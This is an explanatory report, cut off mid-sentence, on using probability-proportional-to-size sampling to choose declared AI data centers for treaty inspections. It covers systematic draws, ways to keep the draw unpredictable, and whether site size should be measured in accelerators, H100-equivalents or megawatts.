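# Choosing AI data centers for inspection with probability proportional to declared size

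## Declaring AI chips and choosing which sites to inspect

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic behind training and running AI models. Most are data-center versions of the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the H100, from the American company Nvidia, is a common reference point for comparing them. To train advanced models, developers put thousands of accelerators together in an AI data center, a building or campus with enough power, cooling and networking for the chips to work as a single machine. Because the chips are expensive and specialized and come from a narrow supply chain, some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by tracking where the chips are and what they are used for.

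Under such an agreement, a state would declare its data centers and admit inspectors to some of them. One way to choose the sites is a lottery in which each site's chance of a visit is proportional to its declared size, measured in accelerators or power capacity. Inspectors would then spend most of their time where most of the chips are. However, the state under inspection supplies the figures, so it could reduce a site's chance of a visit by understating its size.

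### What a state declares

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed model for a declaration, as part of a full draft treaty. The treaty would cover any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to bring all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction.

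A facility, or site, is a data center in the register. Its declared size is the number of accelerators the state reports there. Inspections are needed because this number can differ from the facility's true size, which is the number an accurate count would find.

### What inspectors do on a visit

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe an inspection step by step in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They focus on US export controls, where the aim is to check whether chips have stayed with the approved buyer, but they expect the same methods to work for international agreements. Before the visit, the operator submits an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs. On site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the number on record, read the serial numbers on a random sample, photograph what they have checked, and write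 up any discrepancy.

Inspectors need to check only a random sample of the listed chips, because a large enough sample will probably include a missing one. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *m* chips, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. If a tenth of the chips are missing, a sample of 30 gives a 96% chance. If one in a hundred is missing, a sample of 30 gives only a 26% chance, and inspectors need a sample of 300 to reach 95%.

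In this formula, the chance of detection depends on the share of chips missing, not the size of the site, so inspectors can detect a missing tenth as easily among 200,000 chips as among 15,000. A fixed number of missing chips is harder to detect at a larger site. If 1,500 chips are missing from a site of 15,000, inspectors will very probably discover this by checking about 30 serial numbers, but at a site of 200,000 they would need to check about 400.

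### Missing and surplus accelerators

A state can declare more or fewer accelerators at a site than are actually there. Missing accelerators are those declared at a site but not present. If a state declares 75,000 at a site and only 60,000 are present, 15,000 are missing, and the state may be running them secretly elsewhere. It still declares them because suppliers' records show that it bought them, so it has to account for them.

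Surplus accelerators are those at a facility that are not in its declaration. If a state declares 15,000 accelerators at a site that holds 20,000, the surplus is 5,000. These chips may have been smuggled. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Inspectors need different checks for missing and surplus chips. To find missing chips, they ask to see the chips on the declared list. This check can't reveal a surplus, because the extra chips aren't on the list. To find a surplus, inspectors have to start with the chips in the racks and either count them all or pick some at random and look them up on the list. At the site with 5,000 surplus chips, an average of one in four randomly picked chips would be absent from the list.

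Cheating operators can defend against both checks. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved replacing servers that had already left for China with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Reading the stickers would not have revealed that the accelerators were missing. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check the credentials of the people who meet them, test whether the equipment works, and look for tampering with the labels. A stronger check is to power up a chip and have it prove its identity cryptographically, but this takes more time.

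Surplus chips are easiest to hide in a concealed room. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, looks for such rooms by comparing buildings with their declared floor plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes similar checks for data centers.

### Why inspectors cannot go everywhere

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as a method that states could deploy now, but one that takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald largely agree about the labour required and would reserve on-site visits for high-risk exports.

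Besides costing money, an inspection lets foreigners into a building full of commercial and sometimes military secrets, and states have resisted that before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Soviet objections to on-site inspection, which blocked arms control agreements during the Cold War. It also cites American pharmaceutical companies, which lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. Rivals that did agree to inspections limited their number. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite the precedent of the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year.

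Monitoring equipment can reduce how often inspectors need to revisit a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes jointly monitored entrances and cameras trained on the chips, which would show whether anyone had added or removed accelerators since the last visit. Each count would then stay valid for longer. Inspectors still have to make the count, though, and an agreement that allows only a few visits a year needs a rule for choosing which sites to inspect.

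### Three ways to choose

A hypothetical state with 20 facilities and 1,000,000 accelerators makes the rules easier to compare. The agreement allows inspectors 4 visits a year.

| Number of facilities | Accelerators at each | Accelerators in the group | Share of the state's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 40% |
| 4 | 75,000 | 300,000 | 30% |
| 6 | 30,000 | 180,000 | 18% |
| 8 | 15,000 | 120,000 | 12% |
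| **20** | | **1,000,000** | **100%** |

The selection method deliberately favors sites that declare more chips. Scher and colleagues conclude from data on existing AI supercomputers that relatively few facilities house the vast majority of AI chips.

Working down the list would take inspectors five years, and the state would know which sites would not be inspected until later. Drawing sites by lottery avoids this predictability. With equal-chance selection, every facility has the same selection probability, meaning the chance of being drawn in a given round. Here it is 4 in 20, or 20%. A state gains nothing under this rule by misreporting a site's size, but inspectors mostly visit small sites, because most sites are small. In 63% of years they would visit neither of the two facilities that together hold 40% of the accelerators.

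At the other extreme, inspectors could always choose the largest sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leans this way, recommending that any inspections of data centers cover only the largest clusters and be designed with care for trade secrets. In the example state, the four visits would go to both 200,000-accelerator sites and two of the 75,000-accelerator sites, covering 550,000 accelerators, more than half the total. The drawback is that the 14 smallest sites, which hold 300,000 accelerators in total, would have a selection probability of zero for as long as the rule stood, and the state would know this.

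How much that matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, FLOP for short). By their figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit, and 100,000 would need about a tenth of a day. Even one of the example state's smallest sites, if its 15,000 accelerators were H100s, could exceed the limit in 19 hours, so leaving such sites uninspected would be reckless. If the limit were a thousand times higher, the same site would need more than two years and a 200,000-accelerator site about two months, so concentrating inspections on the largest sites would make much more sense.

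Size-proportional selection falls between these two rules. Any facility can be selected, with probability proportional to its declared size, so inspectors are about 13 times as likely to visit a site that declares 200,000 accelerators as one that declares 15,000. Statisticians call this PPS sampling, for "probability proportional to size".

Choosing sites with probability proportional to declared size affects missing and surplus accelerators differently. If a state lists accelerators it has moved elsewhere, the site they left is more likely to be inspected than its true size would warrant. Declaring a facility smaller than its true size, called understatement, has the opposite effect. It conceals the surplus accelerators on paper and also lowers the chance that inspectors visit the site that holds them. Equal-chance selection avoids this difference because a site's declared size doesn't affect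 its chance of inspection.

This kind of lottery can select only sites that the state has declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that inspectors under an agreement would very likely know of the large clusters, and that violators would turn to small secret data centers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that the search gets difficult below 100. Inspections of declared sites can help indirectly with secret ones. If a secret data center's chips were taken from those listed at a declared site, inspectors visiting that site can discover that they are missing. Inspectors can't detect chips this way if they were never listed. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq the danger of relying on declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the IAEA's failure to detect that country's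 clandestine weapons program partly to its mechanical, facility-by-facility routine, and the agency afterwards moved to assessing each state as a whole.

### Current proposals and US rules

Inspection of declared sites is now a standard part of proposals for AI agreements. Under the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), states declare the large AI clusters on their territory and verifiers check that the declarations are complete. The framework focuses on computing that uses thousands of chips for months. Inspections for undeclared clusters are among its supplementary tools, ranking behind chip-level security features, monitoring devices and whistleblowers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how far the United States and China could cooperate on verification.

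The proposals offer principles for choosing which sites to inspect, but no formula. Scher and colleagues avoid the choice by calling for continuous verification at every declared facility, possibly with resident inspectors or tamper-proof cameras. Their draft obliges states to merge sites if there are too many to monitor. It lets the intensity of monitoring vary with how likely a facility is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Larger clusters must be registered sooner: those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. After registration, a site's size does not affect how often it is visited.

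Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing inspections by risk level and compliance history. They also propose a method closer to size-proportional selection, though they do not present it that way. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, would keep a registry of chips, draw serial numbers at random, and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. A facility with ten times as many registered chips would receive on average ten times as many requests, so drawing chips at random selects sites in proportion to their registered size. Like any check that starts from a list, this method would miss chips that are not in the registry.

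US law already contains parts of a declaration system. Avellar and Grunewald report that Data Center Validated End Users, operators BIS has pre-approved to receive controlled chips, must keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year. For other recipients, who have no such duty, BIS has licence applications and export filings. These show how many chips a buyer has been sent over time, but not how many are in the building today. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the inventory requirement. The newest US controls are based on country and ownership. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), an interim rule announced on November 16, 2026 tightens sales to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, requires exporters and data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers, and requires new licences for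 advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

There are models for the register, the visit and the twice-yearly report, but there seems to be no worked-out rule for weighting one facility against another. Other fields have had to devise such rules. Survey statisticians sample towns and firms with probability proportional to size, and auditors do the same with invoices. Arms inspectors and tax authorities have long experience with people who adjust what they declare to the scrutiny they expect.

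## How sites are drawn in proportion to size

Size-proportional selection rests on a short formula. Suppose inspectors may make *n* visits in a round, facility *i* declares *d_i* accelerators, and the state's declarations add up to *T*. The facility's selection probability is then

π_i = *n* × *d_i* / *T*

This is the site's share of the state's accelerators multiplied by the number of visits. Megawatts could replace accelerators without changing the arithmetic.

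In the example state, *n* is 4 and *T* is 1,000,000, so a site with 200,000 accelerators has a selection probability of 4 × 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.30 for a site with 75,000 accelerators, 0.12 for one with 30,000 and 0.06 for one with 15,000. The probabilities for all 20 sites add up to 2 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.12 + 8 × 0.06 = 4, the number of visits.

The formula gives each site's chance of selection, but inspectors still need a procedure that picks exactly four sites while giving every site that chance. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, call this problem "far from being simple", and statisticians have proposed several dozen solutions.

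### One draw, step by step

Systematic selection is simple enough to do with pencil and paper. Hasler, Eustache and Tillé (2026), in *In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design*, credit the version for unequal probabilities to a 1949 paper by Madow. It has four steps:

1. List the sites and give each a run of consecutive numbers as long as its declared size.
2. Divide the total size by the number of visits. In the example state this gives a step of 1,000,000 / 4 = 250,000.
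3. Pick a random starting number between 1 and 250,000.
4. Keep adding the step to the starting number, and visit every site whose run contains one of the resulting numbers.

With the example state's sites in order of size, the runs are as follows.

| Sites | Declared size of each | Numbers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 1 to 200,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 200,001 to 400,000 |
| 3 to 6 | 75,000 | 400,001 to 700,000 |
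| 7 to 12 | 30,000 | 700,001 to 880,000 |
| 13 to 20 | 15,000 | 880,001 to 1,000,000 |

If the random start is 137,000, the other three numbers are 387,000, 637,000 and 887,000. The first number falls in site 1's run and the second in site 2's. The third falls in site 6's run, which covers 625,001 to 700,000, and the fourth in site 13's, which covers 880,001 to 895,000. Inspectors therefore visit sites 1, 2, 6 and 13.

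Each site's chance of selection is proportional to its declared size. For example, site 6 has a run of 75,000 numbers, so 75,000 of the 250,000 possible starts lead to a visit there, a probability of 0.30. No site can be selected twice, because every run is shorter than the step.

### Keeping the draw unpredictable

This method's weakness is that a fixed list allows very few outcomes. There are 4,845 ways to choose four sites out of 20, but Hasler and colleagues explain that a systematic draw from a fixed list can produce no more different samples than there are sites. The list above allows 19. If the year's first visit is to site 13, a state that knows the list's order can work out that the start was between 130,001 and 145,000. Every start in that range also selects sites 1, 2 and 6, so the state would know the rest of the year's program and could move chips accordingly.

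Shuffling the list before each round solves this, provided the state doesn't learn the new order until the last visit is over. Shuffling doesn't change any site's selection probability. Hartley and Rao (1962) worked out the mathematics of this already well-known procedure in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*.

The state also needs some assurance that the draw was honest. Inspectors who wanted to visit a particular site could choose a start that led there, and the manual for the statistics program SAS, *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, warns that a deliberately chosen start does not give a random sample. The PISA school tests offer a partial model. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), schools are drawn systematically in proportion to their estimated number of 15-year-olds, and an international contractor makes the draw for nearly every country.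 Japan made its own draw for confidentiality, and the contractor then repeated it with the same random numbers to check it.

Repeating a draw confirms that the numbers lead to those sites, but not that anyone picked the numbers at random. To ensure that neither side can control the draw, the inspectors and the state would each supply a sealed number, and the two together would determine the shuffle and the starting point. The inspectors would deposit theirs first, so they couldn't choose it in response to the state's number, and it would stay sealed until the round was over, so the state couldn't predict the result.

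### Other ways to draw

The simplest alternative is to draw with replacement. Inspectors pick one site, with probability equal to its share of the accelerators, put it back in the pool and repeat until they have made four picks. A site's chance of being picked at least once is 1 − (1 − *d_i*/*T*)^*n*, which is 0.59 for the largest sites in the example, well short of 0.80. The chance is lower because inspectors can pick the same site more than once, which would happen in about half of all years. On average, the four picks would cover only 3.4 different sites.

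In a survey, those repeats are a waste because, as *Semiparametric Efficient Inference under Non-Informative Complex Survey Designs* (2026) notes, drawing a unit again reveals no new data. But a data center can change within months of an inspection. If a site can be drawn only once a year, a state knows after a visit that the site won't be inspected again until the next round. Drawing afresh for each visit means that any site can be inspected again, however recent its last inspection. The parties to an agreement might reasonably accept inspecting fewer different sites to keep that possibility open.

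Independent selection, which statisticians call Poisson sampling, gives each site exactly its intended probability of a visit. Inspectors make a separate random decision for each site, visiting a 200,000-accelerator site with probability 0.80 and a 75,000-accelerator site with probability 0.30. A visit to one site doesn't reveal whether the others will be visited. But inspectors can't control the total number of visits. In the example state, they would make exactly four visits in 26% of years, more than four in 35%, and two or fewer in 15%. This variation is awkward if a treaty caps the number of inspections, as New START did.

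*The Theory and Practice of Maximal Brewer Selection with Poisson PRN Sampling*, by Kott and Bailey, describes how the US National Agricultural Statistics Service has used this kind of draw for its crop surveys. Every farm gets a permanent random number between 0 and 1 and enters the sample if that number is below the farm's selection probability. The agency keeps the same numbers because it wants to contact the same farms throughout the year. Inspectors would need new numbers each round, because otherwise a site that was missed once would be missed every time for as long as its selection probability stayed the same.

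Drawing four sites one at a time, each with probability proportional to its size among those left, always yields four different sites, but their overall chances of selection are not proportional to size. Tillé (2021), in *Sampling From Finite Populations*, demonstrates the error for samples of two. After a large site is drawn, the smaller ones no longer compete with it for the remaining picks, so they gain at the expense of the large sites. Yu (2010), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, proves that the chances become more even as the number of picks grows. With four picks in the example state, the largest sites' probability drops from 0.80 to 0.65, while the smallest sites' rises from 0.06 to 0.07.

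| Method | 200,000 | 75,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | Visits in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4 sites |
| Independent (Poisson) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4 sites on average |
| With replacement | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 4 visits, 3.4 sites on average |
| Pick, remove, pick again | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 4 sites |

Some fixed-size methods without replacement keep the exact probabilities and still allow a wide range of possible samples. One of them, conditional Poisson sampling, amounts to repeating the independent draw until it selects exactly four sites. Inspectors would first have to adjust the input probabilities, because otherwise the largest sites would appear in 84% of the accepted draws instead of 80%. Tillé and Wilhelm warn that the calculation is hard because it runs over every possible sample. That is a problem for a survey of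 thousands of firms, but here there are only 4,845 possible samples, which a laptop can handle almost instantly. Diplomats would find the method harder to follow than systematic selection, which can be shown with a shuffled list and a ruler, so systematic selection is probably the better choice for an inspection treaty.

### Sites too large for the formula

If the agreement allows six visits instead of four, the formula gives each of the two largest sites a probability of 6 × 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 1.2, which is impossible. This happens whenever a site's share of the total exceeds 1/*n*. In a systematic draw, such a site has a run longer than the step and can be selected twice.

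The usual remedy is certain selection. Inspectors always visit the two largest sites and divide the other four of their six visits among the remaining sites, which have 600,000 accelerators in total, in proportion to size. A 75,000-accelerator site then has a probability of 4 × 75,000 / 600,000 = 0.5. The 30,000-accelerator sites get 0.2 and the smallest 0.1. The probabilities for all the sites add up to 2 + 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 6, the number of visits. If any of the new probabilities had been above 1, inspectors would have moved those sites to the certain group too and recalculated. Tillé writes the procedure as a single rule in which each site's probability is the smaller of *C* × *d_i* and 1, with *C* set so that the probabilities add up to *n*.

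In the example state, the largest sites' selection probability reaches exactly 1 at five visits, so they are certain to be chosen. At ten visits, the four sites with 75,000 accelerators are also certain to be chosen. Real states may well have sites that are certain to be chosen even with few visits. Tillé and Wilhelm report that business surveys almost always need a group in which every member is selected, because a few firms are much larger than the rest, and AI chips are also concentrated in a few places.

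Selecting some sites with certainty breaks strict proportionality. With six visits, a site with 200,000 accelerators is 10 times as likely to get a visit as one with 15,000, although it is 13 times as large. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2023) point out in *Exact PPS Sampling with Bounded Sample Size* that exact proportions and a fixed sample size are sometimes incompatible. In their example, six items have weight 1, six have weight 4, and the sample must contain ten. For the heavy items to be four times as likely to appear as the light ones, they would need an impossible probability of 4/3. The standard remedy gives the heavy items a probability of 1 and the light ones 2/3, so the light ones are two-thirds as likely to appear as the heavy ones, instead of a quarter as likely.

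The method of Hentschel and colleagues keeps the proportions exact and lets the sample shrink. For the example state with six visits allowed, it gives probabilities of 1, 0.375, 0.15 and 0.075, which add up to five across all the sites. Inspectors would lose one visit every year, and they would still make only five if the treaty allowed ten. Hentschel and colleagues accepted smaller samples because they wanted data for training classifiers and found that exact proportions gave better results. An inspectorate has no comparable use for exact ratios, so it should take the extra visit.

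### A method for estimating totals

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz set out the theory of size-proportional selection in 1943 at the US Census Bureau, which needed accurate figures from samples of places with very unequal populations. *Sample survey theory and methods* recounts that their design divided the places into groups, drew one place from each group with probability proportional to size, and then sampled people within it so that everyone had the same overall chance of selection.

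The same design would work for accelerators. If inspectors draw sites in proportion to size and check 300 serial numbers at each, each chip's chance of being checked is (4 × *d_i* / *T*) × (300 / *d_i*). The site's size cancels out, leaving 1,200 / 1,000,000, or 0.12%, for every declared chip in the state. If all sites were equally likely to be drawn, the chance would be 0.03% for a chip at one of the largest sites and 0.4% at one of the smallest.

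To estimate a total from such a sample, statisticians divide what they find at each site by that site's selection probability and add up the results. Suppose 5% of the accelerators are missing at every site, 50,000 in all, and inspectors count everything at the four sites they visit. At a 200,000-accelerator site they find 10,000 missing and divide by 0.80 to get 12,500. At a 15,000-accelerator site they find 750 missing and divide by 0.06, which also gives 12,500. Every site contributes the same amount, so any four give the correct total of 50,000. Under equal-chance selection, the estimate would range from 15,000, if inspectors visited four of the smallest sites, to 137,500, if they visited the two largest and two of the next size down.

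Both kinds of draw give the right answer on average. *The Survey Statistician* (2023) credits Hansen and Hurwitz with showing, for draws with replacement, that unequal chances of selection need not bias an estimate as long as statisticians know them and none is zero. Montaquila and Kalton note in *Sampling from Finite Populations* that exact sizes are rarely known, so surveys use estimates. A wrong size makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, because the statistician divides by the probability actually used.

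Inspectors of AI chips mainly want to catch a violation if there is one, and a state that cheats has no reason to cheat evenly across its sites. Suppose all 50,000 missing accelerators come from a single 75,000-accelerator site. In 70% of years inspectors would not visit it and would estimate that nothing was missing. In the other 30% they would estimate that 166,667 accelerators were missing. The average is still 50,000, but inspectors care about the 30% chance of finding the violation. Nuclear inspectors judge their work the same way. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes the IAEA's main measure as the probability of finding at least one defective item if a state has diverted a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

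The statistical case for size-proportional selection therefore doesn't automatically carry over from crop surveys to data center inspections. A state can move its chips to the sites that inspectors are least likely to visit, whereas farmers don't move their wheat to avoid a survey. The state may also misstate a site's size deliberately.

### Raising size to a power

Even for estimating totals, strict proportionality is not always best. Hansen and Hurwitz (1949), in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, called it only "sometimes profitable" and gave a method for finding the probabilities that make an estimate most precise at a given cost. A simple family of rules lies between equal-chance and size-proportional selection. Inspectors raise each declared size to a power *g* between 0 and 1 and draw in proportion to the result:

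π_i = *n* × *d_i*^*g* / (sum of *d*^*g* over all sites)

When *g* is 0, every site counts the same. When *g* is 1, the rule is the original formula. With four visits, the example state's probabilities are:

| Power *g* | 200,000 | 75,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | Largest relative to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 3.7 |
| 3/4 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 7.0 |
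| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 13.3 |

Lowering *g* from 1 to 1/2 mainly shifts visits from the two largest sites to the 14 smallest, which together would receive an average of 2.0 visits a year instead of 1.2. The change hardly affects the 75,000-accelerator sites. Lowering *g* also raises the number of visits at which the largest sites are certain to be selected. With six visits and *g* = 3/4, each of them has a 0.92 probability of selection, so no special treatment is needed.

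According to Kott and Bailey, the best selection probability for a farm or firm is proportional to how uncertain survey statisticians are about its answer. This uncertainty usually grows with size, but more slowly, so they put the power *g* between 1/2 and 1 for most business surveys. They report that the statistician Ken Brewer considered 3/4 sensible for many of them.

That figure comes from the errors in crop and business statistics, so it is no guide for data centers. For inspections, the right power depends on how much more harm a state could do by cheating at a large site than at a small one. A training limit as low as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which even the smallest sites could exceed within a day, is a reason to choose a low power. With a much higher limit, a power close to 1 would be easier to defend.

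## Measuring size by accelerators, computing power or megawatts

The selection formula works with any measure of size, but the choice of measure changes which sites inspectors visit. A state could declare how many accelerators a site has, how much computing they can do, or how much electricity the site can use. Two entries in *AI data centers updates*, a log of estimates by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, show how far these measures can diverge. The figures are from late October and early November 2026.

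| Site | Accelerators | Computing power, in H100s | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu, China | 172,800 | 53,000 | 197 MW |
| Lake Mariner, United States | 125,600 | 293,000 | 210 MW |

Wuhu has 38% more accelerators than Lake Mariner, but nearly half are H20s, which Nvidia made less powerful to comply with US export rules for China. Lake Mariner uses Google's TPU v7 and has 5.5 times as much computing power. In megawatts, the two sites are almost the same size.

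### Counting chips and weighting them

A count of accelerators is the easiest measure for inspectors to verify, because they can compare it with the serial numbers in the racks. The agreement still has to define what counts as one accelerator. Nvidia's GB200, for example, is a "superchip" that contains two GPUs, so a GB200 NVL72 server can be counted as 36 superchips or 72 GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, industry sources that report "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. If the agreement didn't specify the unit, a state could halve a site's declared size by counting superchips.

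A plain count also gives old and new chips equal weight. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

A weighted count takes account of this by converting every chip into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second / (1.979 × 10^15)

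The last number is the H100's peak rate, and "8-bit" refers to the precision of the arithmetic. A TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100s and each GPU in a GB200 as 2.5. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 next-generation Rubin GPUs at 1.26 × 10^18 operations per second, so each Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100s.

These weights depend on the type of arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the choice to matter little in most cases, because a chip's speed usually doubles when the precision halves. Rubin is an exception because, by Nvidia's figures, it is more than four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. In 16-bit terms, it counts as only about 4 H100s. Nvidia also normally quotes speeds "with sparsity" in its data sheets, a shortcut that doubles the figure but doesn't apply to most uses. An agreement would therefore need its own table of weights, with a new entry for every chip model.

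Even with an agreed table, peak speed is an imperfect guide to what a chip can do. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many agents a system can serve at once. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 system served 57.5 agents per GPU in this test and an older H200 system served 1.4, a 41-fold difference, although the newer GPU's peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times the older one's.

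### Three kinds of megawatts

A site's grid connection is the power that the utility can supply to it. Its total facility power is the most that the whole site can use, including cooling and lighting. Its IT power is the capacity needed for the computing equipment alone. The ratio between the last two is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

peak PUE = total facility power / IT power

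Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence about a site. The yearly averages that operators publish tend to be lower, because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09.

In a stock-market filing, SpaceXAI described the first cluster at Colossus 2, its data center in Memphis, as about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets this as the power for the servers. Other computing equipment adds 14%, for an IT power of 239 MW. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, total facility power would be between 287 and 335 MW. An operator could therefore honestly report the same chips as 210 MW or as much as 335 MW, depending on which equipment it counts.

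IT power is the best of the three measures for selecting sites for inspection. If states declared total facility power, a site with a peak PUE of 1.4 would appear 17% larger than one with the same servers and a peak PUE of 1.2, only because its cooling was less efficient.

The grid connection can be an even less accurate measure, because it leaves out power generated on site or nearby. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, cites a utility document from May 2025 showing that the older Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had requested another 150 MW. Colossus 2 gets power from turbines at a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi, and a declaration based on its grid connection would omit that supply.

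All three figures describe capacity, which is usually higher than actual consumption. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance keep average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. If the agreement used electricity bills instead, a state could make a site look smaller by running it less in the months before a declaration.

### Equal power, different chips

Suppose all the accelerators in the example state are GPUs from GB200 systems. A site with 75,000 of them needs 163 MW of IT power at Colossus 2's rate of 239 MW for 110,000. Now suppose one of the state's four sites of this size replaces its GPUs with Rubins and keeps the same IT power.

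Nvidia's specifications for a 100 MW data center list 40,000 Rubins. If the 100 MW refers to IT power, the upgraded site has room for about 65,200. With four visits a year, the three measures give these selection probabilities:

| Measure | Site with GB200 GPUs | Site with Rubins | Probability, GB200 site | Probability, Rubin site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 75,000 | 65,200 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
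| IT power | 163 MW | 163 MW | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| H100-equivalents | 190,000 | 576,000 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

If size is measured by number of accelerators, the upgrade makes a visit slightly less likely, although the site can now do three times as much computing. With H100-equivalents as the measure, the site becomes the most likely in the state to be drawn, ahead of the two with 200,000 older chips, whose probability falls to 0.69. If Nvidia's 100 MW figure also covers cooling, even more Rubins would fit, and the gap in computing power would be wider.

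Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that planned upgrades will take the site from 237 to 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028 and raise its computing power from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who measured size in megawatts would record growth of two-thirds, although the site's computing power had more than quadrupled.

Export controls can produce the same kind of gap between countries. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Based on estimates from early November, it had 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing power.

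No fixed conversion rate would solve this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every 7 months and the record for IT power every 10 months. At those rates, computing power per megawatt at the record sites grows about 1.4-fold a year, so a conversion rate written into a treaty would soon be out of date.

### Half-filled halls, ordinary servers and growing sites

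A site's power capacity can be in place before its chips are. If a 163 MW site in the example state has filled only half its racks, it has 37,500 accelerators. Its selection probability is 0.16 when sites are drawn by accelerators, but still 0.30 when they are drawn by IT power. The extra visits are of some use, since a hall with spare power and cooling is a convenient place to put surplus accelerators.

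Ordinary servers cause the same error. If half of the 163 MW runs websites and databases, measuring by IT power again makes the site look about twice as large as counting its 37,500 accelerators would. The extra visits are harder to justify in this case. Inspectors can leave ordinary servers out if the state declares a separate figure for AI equipment, but they would have to go inside to check that figure.

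Growth is a problem for all three measures. Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2 at 239 MW in January 2026, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. It was still the largest operating site in September, at the same power. By November 6, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's latest figures show Colossus 2 as the largest again, with 1,246 MW.

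Smaller sites can grow even faster in relative terms. Lake Mariner went from 42 to 210 MW in a single step at the end of October. If one of the example state's smallest sites grew fivefold just after a declaration, its selection probability would remain 0.06 until the next update, instead of rising to 0.28. The state would have declared honestly, but inspectors would be using an outdated size. Updates every 90 days, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would limit the delay but wouldn't prevent a large jump between updates. Requiring a fresh declaration immediately before each draw would be better.

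### What outsiders can check without entering

Power leaves the most visible traces. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and estimates IT power from the cooling:

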